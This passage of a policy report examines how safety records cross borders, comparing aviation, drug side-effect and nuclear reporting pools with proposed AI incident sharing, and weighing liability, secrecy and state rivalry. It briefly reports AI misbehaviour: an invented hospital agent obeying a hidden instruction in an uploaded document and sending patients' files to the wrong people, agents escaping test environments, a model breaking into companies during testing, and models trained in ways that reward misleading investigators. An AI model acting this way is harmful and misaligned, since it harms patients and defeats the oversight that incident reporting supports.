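Whether data can be shared may depend more on a legal agreement than on how sensitive the data is. Since 2017, an agreement between the EU and the United States has covered the personal data that their police and prosecutors exchange. Congress first passed a law that lets Europeans sue US agencies over certain misuse of this data, which removed an obstacle to sharing criminal records that still blocks the sharing of medical records. Eiss proposes extending the same principles to health research. Regulators who want to exchange AI logs would need a similar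 agreement, and the police agreement took years to negotiate.

Such delays are a bigger problem for AI regulators than for medical researchers. The genes that raise the risk of diabetes did not change while the Finnish partnership was on hold. But an AI model may be out of use within two years, and a report delayed that long would then be too late to protect its users.

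## Shared data that kept crossing borders: aviation, medicines and nuclear plants

Aviation authorities, medicines agencies and nuclear regulators have exchanged safety records across borders for decades, and China and Russia have joined all three exchanges. These exchanges are the best evidence for the pooling view. They also resemble an AI incident pool more closely than NIH's studies do, because analysts can usually learn from an accident or a side effect without knowing who was involved.

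### The treaty duty to investigate air accidents

Under Article 26 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, which has 193 parties, a country must open an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has an accident on its territory involving death, serious injury or a serious technical defect. ICAO's *Accident Investigation*, a fact sheet from the UN's civil aviation agency, explains that Annex 13 to the convention lets other countries take part, including those where the aircraft was designed, built or registered and the airline's home country. Foreign investigators therefore see evidence while the inquiry is still running. In March 2022, six months after China's Data Security Law took effect, a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed, killing 132 people. American investigators helped to download its cockpit voice recorder at their laboratory in Washington.

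ICAO's *Annex 13* notes that Article 26 of the treaty obliges a country to follow ICAO's procedure only as far as its own laws permit. But the treaty gives officials a recognised reason to disclose evidence and specifies who should receive it, so they don't have to look for a legal basis for sharing it after each crash.

Air accident investigators send out both a written report and a set of coded data for ICAO's accident database, ADREP. *ADREP Reporting* (Mistos, 2024) warns countries not to confuse the two. A preliminary version of the written report is due within 30 days, according to *Publication of Final Reports* (ACI Europe, ECA, FSF, IATA, ICCAIA, IFALPA and IFATCA, 2025), a joint paper by aviation industry and staff groups. The duty to notify ICAO covers accidents to aircraft of more than 2,250 kg and to all turbojets.

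The coded record is short. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation, lists its fields as the class of event, date, place, aircraft manufacturer and model, phase of flight, category of accident and codes for what happened. None of these fields identifies a person. They correspond fairly closely to the time, model version and description in the invented hospital report, and those three fields could also leave any of the four countries freely. According to ICAO's *Accident/Incident Data Reporting (ADREP)*, countries can enter the data in a free online form or link their national database to ICAO's.

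Many countries never finish their written reports on air accidents. ACVFFI, a federation of crash victims' families, complained of delayed and missing reports in *Publication of Final Accident Investigation Reports* (2025). *Driving Safety*, a paper by the airline, manufacturer and pilot associations IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA, found that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 had led to a final report. A later airline industry figure for 2019 to 2023 is 63%, but only 19% in Africa, according to UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports* also describes progress.

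Data laws do not seem to be the main cause of the missing reports. IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA blame a lack of money, expertise and trained investigators, and add that some investigators answer to the ministry or regulator whose conduct they may have to criticise. Secrecy did matter in the case of the China Eastern crash. Under the treaty, China sent ICAO a preliminary report on time, within weeks of the crash, but FlightGlobal found in 2024 that no final report had appeared. In 2025 the Chinese aviation regulator refused a request for information about the crash, saying that disclosure could endanger national security and social stability.

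### Reports that pilots can file without punishment

Scheduled airlines had only 85 accidents on about 38 million flights in 2025, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*. Investigators therefore learn much of what they know from near misses, which often only the crew notices. Crews will not report their own mistakes if they can lose their licence for doing so.

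The United States has the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. The space agency NASA runs the system and has no power to punish anyone in aviation. Its staff remove names before they analyse a report. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may not use a report against the person who filed it unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

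The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a US scheme, but its reports cross borders because NASA publishes many of them in a database that anyone can search. NASA needs no agreement with another government to do this. It can publish the reports because they no longer identify anyone and because a description of a confused landing is of little use to an attacker.

### How the EU pools aviation reports

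European countries have gone further by making pooling compulsory. Under *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and other staff must report events that may pose a significant risk within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the aviation authority. The authority enters the report in a national database and must copy it to a central European repository within 30 days. If it sees that another member state may need to act, it must tell that state as soon as possible. The AI Act has no equivalent duty to send every report to every member state.

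The law distinguishes two levels of de-identification. A "disidentified" report contains no names or addresses of people. An "anonymised" report also omits the airline and anything else that could reveal who was involved. National databases may not hold personal details, but they do hold the aircraft's registration, serial number and operator. Regulators in the EU therefore know which airline and aircraft a report concerns, while outsiders may see only the anonymised version.

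The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) explains that, under a 2003 directive, EU countries removed so much from their aviation safety reports that other authorities could not see crucial facts. Some governments also withheld reports because they feared that others would use them to compare airlines' safety records for marketing. The current law therefore lets authorities see more, but nobody may use the reports to assign blame or for any purpose other than safety. Governments generally must not prosecute unintentional violations that they learn about only from a report, though national criminal law takes precedence and gross negligence is not protected.

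Foreign aviation authorities can ask the Commission for information from the repository. The Commission decides each request on its merits, never gives direct access, and may supply only what the stated purpose strictly requires. The recipient may not pass the information on without consent. The Commission can also agree to send a foreign authority anonymised information regularly. These rules, which lawmakers designed for safety records, are much more specific than the AI Act's clause on confidential exchanges with foreign regulators.

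The repository held about 2.5 million reports from 31 countries at the end of 2019, up from 1.1 million five years earlier. But industry representatives told the European Commission that staff still did not report everything, and 23 of 25 at one workshop said it was unclear what authorities did with the reports. Eleven member states had failed to designate a body to protect people who report. Staff occasionally left personal data in a record by mistake, and in small companies colleagues could guess from the circumstances who had filed a report.

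### Side effects of medicines

Medicines agencies pool reports on a larger scale. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, ten countries began in 1968 to combine their reports of suspected side effects through a World Health Organization (WHO) programme. More than 150 countries are now full members of the programme. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation, keeps the reports in a database called VigiBase, which holds more than 40 million.

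A report usually comes from a doctor, patient or drug company. In the EU, a company must report a serious suspected side effect within 15 days, which is also the AI Act's usual limit for serious incidents. A national centre collects the reports, checks them and forwards them in a standard electronic format that uses one international code list for medicines and another for reactions. The record gives the patient's age and sex but not the name. Software in Uppsala also looks for reports so similar that they are probably duplicates, a problem that any shared pool of AI incident reports would also have.

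Analysts then search for signals, meaning combinations of a drug and a reaction that appear together more often than chance would explain. They calculate how many reports should mention both if the two were unrelated:

expected = (reports on the drug × reports of the reaction) / all reports

and compare this with the observed number:

IC = log₂[(observed + ½) / (expected + ½)]

IC stands for "information component". A value of zero means that the pair appears as often as expected. The added halves keep small counts from producing extreme values. If the lower end of the 95% interval around the IC is above zero, doctors and pharmacists read the individual reports, because coincidence, publicity or the patient's illness can also produce a high value.

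Suppose the pool has a million reports, of which 2,000 concern a certain drug and 5,000 concern liver failure. We would expect ten reports to mention both. If the pool contains 30, the IC is about 1.5 and its lower limit about 0.9, so the pair stands out. In a country that holds a tenth of the reports, in the same proportions, the expected number would be one and the actual number three. The ratio is the same, but the lower limit is now about −0.8, and the country's analysts would see nothing unusual. The method doesn't require names or a count of how many people took the drug, but everyone must use the same code for liver failure.

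Most side effects never reach the database. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that a median of 94% went unreported. The pooled reports are still useful because analysts look for unusual proportions, which doesn't require a full count. This method can fail if people report one kind of reaction much less often than others, or if publicity suddenly makes them report more.

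### How drug reports met the GDPR and Chinese data rules

Three things make it easier to share European drug reports under the GDPR. The GDPR lets authorities process health data to ensure the "quality and safety of health care and of medicinal products", as long as EU or national law provides for it. Another EU regulation does so by requiring the European Medicines Agency to make all reports of suspected side effects in the EU available to the WHO. The data also goes first to Sweden, where the GDPR still applies. The agency has forwarded reports for all member states since November 2017, and continued after the GDPR took effect six months later.

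NIH had none of these advantages. Its partners needed a contract for each exchange, whereas the medicines agency shares reports because a statute requires it to. A cancer study may also need years of detailed data on each patient, while a side-effect report can be useful with only a few codes. Even those codes could identify someone with a rare illness, so removing the name would not have been enough without the legal basis.

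China joined the programme in 1998, and its national centre received about 2.4 million reports in 2023. Public totals do not show how many it forwards to Uppsala. China's ban on giving stored data to foreign law-enforcement bodies probably does not apply, since the Uppsala centre cannot fine or prosecute anyone. Companies have had more difficulty than the government, because a foreign drugmaker in China that sends patient-level reports to its head office must follow the rules on exporting health data. In 2024 Lingang, a free-trade area in Shanghai, put drug-safety monitoring on a list of data that companies there can export with fewer formalities. Officials could write such a rule because drug-safety reporting, unlike AI incident reporting so far, was already a recognised activity with a standard form.

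### Events at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators share fewer records with fewer people. In 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau, a Swiss plant built by the American company Westinghouse, and the operators closed off the leak within minutes. American regulators learned of this near miss only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a valve with the same function stuck open and the operators did not notice for over two hours. Nobody had a duty to report the Swiss event to the American regulators, though no data law prevented it.

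The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) set up a reporting system soon afterwards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) extended it to other countries in 1983. The two agencies now run it together as the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). Nearly every country with a working nuclear power plant takes part, just over 30 in all. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA has separate systems for fuel plants and research reactors.

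A national coordinator, usually at the regulator, chooses events with lessons for others and writes a report on what happened, why, and what the plant changed. The report also includes codes for the type of plant, the failed system and the cause. Only approved users in member countries can read it, but the public gets a summary of the main lessons every few years.

The system has collected more than 4,000 reports in over four decades, usually fewer than a hundred a year, while VigiBase receives more than that yearly number in an average morning. But each nuclear report explains a cause that engineers have already investigated, whereas a side-effect report often records only a doctor's suspicion. Selection is also the system's main weakness, because each government decides which events to report. The IAEA's safety advisers complained in 2008 that countries differed widely in how much they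 reported.

Participation is voluntary, although members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, are expected to share important experience through existing channels. Article 27 of the treaty leaves national secrecy rules in place, so members can still protect personal data, commercial secrets and national security information. An AI safety record contains the same three kinds of restricted data. The nuclear pool therefore operates within restrictive laws by leaving out the data those laws protect.

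### What gets the records across

| | Air accidents | EU aviation reports | Medicines | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to share** | Treaty, within national law | EU statute | EU statute; elsewhere membership rules | Voluntary, encouraged by treaty |
| **Personal details** | None in the coded data | No names in databases | Age and sex, no name | Hardly any |
| **Common codes** | Yes | Yes, the same as ICAO's | Yes | Yes, with a narrative |
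| **Who can read the records** | Final reports are usually public | EU authorities; others on request | National centres; public sees totals | Approved users only |
| **Limits on use** | Investigators may not assign blame | Safety purposes only | Reporters stay confidential | Members may not publish reports |
| **Known gap** | Many final reports missing | Unclear how many events go unreported | About 94% of side effects unreported | Governments choose the events |

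All four pools use common codes and need few personal details. Their other features vary and can partly replace one another. The nuclear system has no strict duty to report, but its restricted access makes governments more willing to share reports voluntarily. Air accident reports are mostly public, and a treaty requires countries to write them. For an AI pool with neither a duty to report nor restricted access, the only close precedents here are schemes like ASRS, which depend on protecting the person who reports.

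All four pools have survived, and most were running before the privacy laws existed, so lawmakers who knew about them could accommodate them. An AI pool would have to start under laws that were written without it in mind.

### What happened after Russia invaded Ukraine

The pools lost some cooperation after 2022 but did not break up. Russia lost its seat on ICAO's governing council in 2022 and failed to regain it in 2025, but it remains a member of ICAO. ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025) lists four accidents in Russia that year on commercial flights by larger aircraft, including the crash of an Antonov An-24 that killed 48 people. The list does not prove that Russia reported these accidents, because ICAO's validation group could have learned of them from other sources.

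A crash in December 2024 is better evidence, because the flight recorders went to a neutral laboratory under the treaty even though one participant in the inquiry had probably caused the crash. An Azerbaijani airliner came under fire over Russia and crashed in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan led the inquiry, Azerbaijan and Russia took part, and Brazilian investigators read the recorders because a Brazilian company had built the aircraft. Kazakhstan published a preliminary report within six weeks.

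Boeing and Airbus did stop giving Russian airlines technical support in March 2022, when Western governments imposed sanctions. The EU later exempted work on ICAO's technical standards from its sanctions. The coded facts about an accident kept crossing borders, but without the manufacturer's own knowledge. This matters for AI because, in the hospital case, the missing knowledge would be the American developer's account of what its update changed.

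The OECD suspended Russia from its Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) in May 2022. Russia still belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a country can use the reporting system that the two agencies run jointly without being in the NEA, as China does. Having two hosts therefore made it harder for a suspension from one to stop the sharing of reports. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia sends as many as before.

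Russia and China also remain in the WHO's medicines programme. The United States, which has supplied nearly half of VigiBase, left the WHO in January 2026. The American regulator publishes most of the coded content of its side-effect reports, so the Uppsala centre could still collect it if direct deliveries stopped.

### What the study of nine industries concluded for AI

Singapore's leaders have used aviation as their model for sharing AI incidents, most recently in CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026) and in Wong's proposal for a pilot project. Wei and Heim (2025) compare incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They conclude, however, that it is unclear whether the FAA's voluntary schemes suit AI.

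American officials copied aviation's ASRS for rail and hired NASA to run the copy. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they found it ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to disclose technical details. Some of the FAA's other schemes depend on trade unions, which are rare at AI companies. An aviation incident also stays within one industry, while a single AI model can fail in a bank, a school and a hospital on the same day.

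Wei and Heim suggest several channels because one system rarely serves both learning and punishment well. They favour mandatory reports to a regulator for severe harm and voluntary reports, preferably to a body that cannot punish, for near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a pool limited to serious incidents would miss most of the lessons. They also want clear definitions, since companies exploit vague ones. When some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

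The study covers American institutions and does not examine whether reports can cross borders. But its findings suggest that a pool of AI incident reports could fail for the same reasons as the rail scheme, even within a single country with no transfer restrictions.

AI incident reporting also lacks the common codes that all four pools have. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that the two main public databases of AI incidents classify harm differently, so researchers cannot easily combine them. One of them, the AI Incident Database, had linked 2,813 reports to 547 incidents by September 2023.

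### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI developer can replace a model overnight and keep its name, whereas airlines fly the same aircraft design for decades and a drug's molecule never changes. The pool would therefore need a code for the exact version, much as the EU's aviation form includes the aircraft's series and serial number. Reports would also need to arrive faster, so the duty to warn other countries at once is a better precedent than the 30 days European authorities have to copy a report. That deadline is reasonable for an aircraft, but the faulty model in the hospital case might have spread to hundreds of clinics by then.

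**Frontier AI has few developers, and they are in rival countries.** Aviation is similar, since Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners. But an accident report rarely helps a rival build a better aircraft, while details of how a frontier model works might help a rival developer. Even in aviation, manufacturers' information is shared less well across borders than accident data. Flight Safety Foundation's *Strengthening Global Airworthiness Oversight*, which Singapore and Britain co-sponsored, found weaknesses in how countries pass on information about keeping aircraft safe to fly.

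AI failures are more like drug side effects than plane crashes, because someone must first suspect a connection. If a hospital's AI agent sends a patient someone else's file, the patient may throw it away and the hospital may never learn of the mistake. AI incidents are therefore more likely to be under-reported on the scale that Hazell and Shakir found for side effects than to be reported as fully as aviation accidents. Analysts could search a shared pool of AI reports for unusual combinations of model version and failure type, just as they search drug reports for unusual combinations of drug and reaction. That would work only if many users reported, because the method finds little in a few dozen records.

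**Reports that could enable attacks.** The wording that fooled the hospital's agent could fool thousands of others, whereas a side-effect report does not help anyone to poison a patient. Wei and Heim treat security incidents separately because sharing details of vulnerabilities carries risks that sharing safety hazards mostly does not. The IAEA similarly records thefts of nuclear material and plant failures in different databases. AI incidents are harder to divide because the hidden instruction that caused the hospital's failure is also a method of attack. A coded entry such as "obeyed an instruction in an uploaded document" would warn other hospitals without repeating the instruction, but engineers would still need the exact words to fix the model.

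Evaluation results have no real counterpart in these pools, which collect things that went wrong in use. The nearest is ICAO's audit programme, in which inspectors use standard questions to score how well each government oversees aviation. ICAO reports an average of 77.5% for its European region in 2025. The scores are comparable because one organisation sets the questions and trains the inspectors. The British institute's score of 83 out of 100 is harder to compare with others because no common organisation sets the questions or trains the testers. ICAO can also reuse its questions in public, because a government that prepares for them becomes safer. This doesn't work for AI models, because training on the test questions only makes them look more capable.

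## Secrecy, liability and rivalry as other reasons why records are not shared

Few companies joined the American rail scheme that copied aviation's reporting system, although its reports never had to leave the United States. This suggests checking whether AI records are shared within their own country. If a record does not reach other companies or regulators there, something other than restrictions on cross-border transfers is preventing it from being shared.

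If a company does not share a record even at home, the test does not prove that the transfer restriction is harmless. The company may have its own reasons to withhold a record that the restriction would have blocked anyway. Privacy law can also block sharing at home, so it helps to ask whether the withheld material contained personal data. The hospital in the invented case, for example, needs a legal basis to show its logs to anyone. Large AI companies are never purely domestic, so a lawyer may advise against telling a Californian regulator something that a claimant could use in a German court.

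### Records that did not circulate at home

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, in 2018. He expected a network of companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped". He does not mention data laws among the causes.

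He finds that the main cause is a conflict between engineers and lawyers inside companies. Engineers need a frank account of what failed and why, but lawyers worry that someone suing the company could obtain it through discovery, the procedure by which each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. A claimant normally has to show harm, and an incident report records it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome.

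Many companies therefore collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which don't describe an event as a harm. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make each company's products safer but would do little for anyone else. In the hospital case, the German software firm's engineers might receive the instruction "ignore commands inside uploaded letters", but a competitor whose software had the same weakness would not hear about it.

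McGregor thinks governments have held back because data on harms could increase the liability of powerful companies. Security data is less contentious, so he suggests that governments start with AI security incidents and label them as such. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting. Although data on security incidents may be easier to collect, it is often harder to share because the details can help attackers.

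Some delays in disclosing AI incidents in 2026 had no apparent connection to data law. During a test by an outside laboratory, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies. Google told the public almost two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. GovAI found that the public learned of other recent incidents mainly through voluntary disclosures and outside investigators.

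In other cases nobody had a record to share. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. The paper adds that developers of open-weight models cannot easily observe what goes wrong once other people run copies. It also warns that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and incident investigators, so even a complete report may be wrong.

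Lawmakers have had trouble finding out what companies must report. In a September letter (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science and technology committee, asked Britain's AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether they were adequate.

Data laws do not appear to have stopped anyone from sending a finished report abroad in any publicly known AI incident from 2026. Such cases may exist, since a company that drops a transfer on legal advice rarely announces it. But in most of the known failures to share, the company had not noticed the incident or had chosen not to disclose it.

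### Liability and the case for safe harbours

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents, accusing the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

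Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give him details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with his office. No court has yet decided who is right. If Bonta is right, OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, withheld records from its own state's attorney general even under subpoena.

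California's case against OpenAI gives other companies a reason to write less down. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. A near-miss report documents such signs, so it could help a pool warn others before anyone is hurt, but it could also help a claimant prove that the company knew of the danger.

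Withholding incident records also carries a legal risk, because much of the complaint concerns alleged deception. If OpenAI had published all 80 incidents, Bonta would have found it harder to accuse the company of misleading the public, though perhaps easier to accuse it of recklessness.

Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person misled. Bonta also wants the court to order repayments, the surrender of any resulting profits and changes to the company's practices.

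Liability grows with the harm an incident causes, unlike the largely fixed cost of complying with transfer rules. Fear of lawsuits is therefore likely to suppress reports of the most serious incidents.

GovAI's proposed trials of safe harbours would address this fear. The argument for them is that a regulator cannot punish incidents it never hears about, so by waiving some penalties it gains reports it would not otherwise receive. The US aviation regulator takes this approach with pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA.

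The argument against a safe harbour is that liability compensates victims and makes companies careful. Under a safe harbour, a developer could test a dangerous model recklessly, report the result promptly and escape the penalty. The aviation scheme is an imperfect precedent because it mainly protects individuals who could lose their licences, whereas a safe harbour for AI developers would protect the corporation that decided how much to spend on safeguards. Bonta's case would be weaker if a safe harbour had stopped him from using OpenAI's count of 80 incidents. The choice depends on whether the threat of penalties prevents more incidents than it leads companies to hide, and nobody has measured this for AI.

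A narrower safe harbour could protect the report while still letting courts see the facts. American hospitals have had such a rule since the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Claimants generally cannot use the analyses that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation, but they can still use the patient's medical record. In the invented case, a similar rule would let patients sue over the misdirected letters but not quote the hospital's candid explanation of its mistake.

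Such protection usually ends at the border. An American rule does not bind a German court, so a company might report freely to an American body and still refuse to send a copy to an international pool. In that case, differences between countries' liability laws obstruct cross-border sharing, and would do so even if every data localisation law were repealed.

Legal protection may not be enough to encourage reporting, and it may not always be necessary. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

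### Commercial secrecy

Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's findings are not strictly an evaluation result, because METR measured a company's progress rather than one model's behaviour. But they raise the same problem, because readers need the underlying material to judge the conclusion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company could redact anything that was not public, while METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could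 and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

Both organisations are American, and the redactions apply to American and foreign readers alike, so data law cannot be the main cause of them.

The missing evidence can affect judgements about safety. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A foreign institute with only the public version would struggle to decide who was right about the threshold.

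Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full evidence. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused a week later, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could help competitors move faster. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Neither White's letter nor Byrne's reply mentions a data law.

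Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something may not justify keeping it from a committee that can read it in private. This is partly persuasive, but every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a leaked method for speeding up AI research could be very valuable to a rival. Refusing to share records also has risks. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that governments that know less than the industry must either act on limited information or wait for proof that may come too late.

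Commercial secrecy is a smaller obstacle to sharing most incident reports. In the hospital case, only the American developer's explanation of its update would raise the concern Anthropic cited.

### Security

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld a different kind of finding in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

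The case for secrecy is stronger here than in the METR dispute. Anyone who learned the methods might be able to attack systems that other people still use, and replacing cryptography takes time. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. The hospital's software firm, by contrast, could within days remove its agent's ability to attach files.

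Secrecy may not protect users for long. The companies themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two laboratories have found weaknesses independently, though it is unclear from the joint statement whether they found the same ones. Defenders abroad therefore need at least a warning and advice on what to replace, even if they never see the attack. The joint statement provides both, along with confirmation that the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected and a call to switch to them faster.

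The companies told Washington first, and The Record reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. No data localisation law determined which governments learned first. A government that learns of a weakness early could use it for spying before other countries have repaired their systems. Foreigners already worry about this with China's rule on software flaws, and they could reasonably worry about it with the American arrangement too.

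### Rivalry between states

Rivalry makes governments suspicious of records that would otherwise be harmless to share. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice.

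The accusation affects safety records because a test transcript consists largely of a model's outputs. In the invented evaluation, the score of 83 out of 100 would be useless for distillation, but if the British institute put its transcripts into a pool with Chinese members, the American developer might object that the institute was supplying training data to competitors. A hundred transcripts would probably add little to the much larger sets of outputs normally used for distillation, but they would come from an unreleased model and could show how it solves difficult tasks.

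Neither the United States nor China joined the September call for shared incident reporting or the Paris Declaration. Rivalry may be the reason, but the US government may instead prefer a system that it runs. It has been building its own arrangements with companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta.

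Rivalry also affects some records less than others. It did not stop American investigators from helping China after the airliner crash of 2022. A report of an AI agent's failure in a hospital could be similarly uncontroversial, but the capabilities of an unreleased frontier model are much closer to what the two countries are competing over.

### Withholding over unequal benefits

Governments sometimes withhold data because they expect others to profit from it. In early 2007 Indonesia had suffered more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It stopped sending virus samples to laboratories working with the WHO after learning that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia had supplied the virus for free but feared its own people would not be able to get the vaccine.

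Other countries needed the samples to see how the virus was changing, so the refusal endangered them too. WHO members settled the dispute in 2011 with a framework for pandemic flu. Companies that use the WHO's flu laboratories now help pay for the system, and vaccine makers that receive samples agree to provide some of their products, or other help, in a pandemic.

The same disagreement is holding up a wider system. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it cannot take effect without an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Negotiators have been unable to agree on that annex since July 2025 (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The advocacy group Third World Network reports that a round in September ended without consensus even on basic matters such as the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan,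 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round in November, governments were aiming to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

African countries have proposed what amounts to data localisation to secure those benefits. Under their "federated model", pathogen samples and data would always stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would have to accept the holder's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access. Pakistan's delegate responded to the objection that companies can often find genetic sequences elsewhere by saying that countries share quickly and confidently "when they can see what comes back". Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said that no country wanted to depend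 on charity in the next pandemic.

An AI pool could provoke a similar complaint. Hospitals in Indonesia or Kenya might supply reports that help an American developer improve a model, and then pay full price for the improved version. Their governments could reasonably ask for something in return, such as early warnings, free repairs or help testing models in local languages.

They would often have less bargaining power than Indonesia had in 2007, because many hospitals can report the same AI fault, while a new virus strain may circulate in only one country. The exception would be failures specific to a local language or health system. A pool of reports also produces early warnings as a by-product, whereas a vaccine takes a manufacturer years of work and money. An agreement on AI incident reports should therefore be easier to reach than the pathogen annex, at least if all members receive the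 warnings at the same time.

### Why data laws still matter

A record reaches a pool only if its holder is willing to send it and the law allows it to go. In an invented example, companies hold 100 useful records, are willing to share ten, and may lawfully send half of those abroad. The pool gets five records, and repealing the data laws would add only five more. If safe harbours and better confidentiality rules made companies willing to share 80, the pool would get 40, and repeal would add another 40. Data laws can therefore seem unimportant now but become a serious obstacle once companies are willing to share more.

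A holder that is reluctant to share records can also use the law as a respectable excuse. A developer that fears a lawsuit can tell a foreign regulator that privacy law forbids the transfer, without mentioning that fear. The regulator will find this hard to disprove when lawyers disagree about what the law permits, as they did over medical research. It could ask again for a version without personal data. If the developer still refuses, privacy law is probably not its real reason.

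Indonesia's refusal similarly began with a grievance about vaccines. The government then justified the refusal by citing countries' sovereign rights over their biological resources under the Convention on Biological Diversity. In the AI disputes of 2026, by contrast, companies have had little need for a legal excuse. Anthropic openly cited competition when it refused Byrne's committee and security when it withheld the cryptographic methods. The argument that laws serve as excuses is therefore plausible, but it rests on few known cases.

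Data laws can also become stricter after a political break and outlast it. Russia has required companies to store its citizens' personal data in the country since 2015. In July 2025, three years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it also prohibited companies from using databases abroad when they collect such data, though the timing does not prove that the war caused the change. China's Data Security Law explicitly allows the government to retaliate with reciprocal measures against countries that discriminate against China in data-related trade or investment.

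A company that refuses to share records can change its mind in a day, after a change of management or a promise of confidentiality. But if governments write a refusal into law during a quarrel, a hospital that wants to report a fault years later may need a legislature to change the law.

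## Ways to share safety records within these laws

Governments can start pooling safety records without repealing their data laws, because many useful fields fall outside those laws. The main designs differ in whether they send a short record, the answer to a question, a whole file or a warning across the border.

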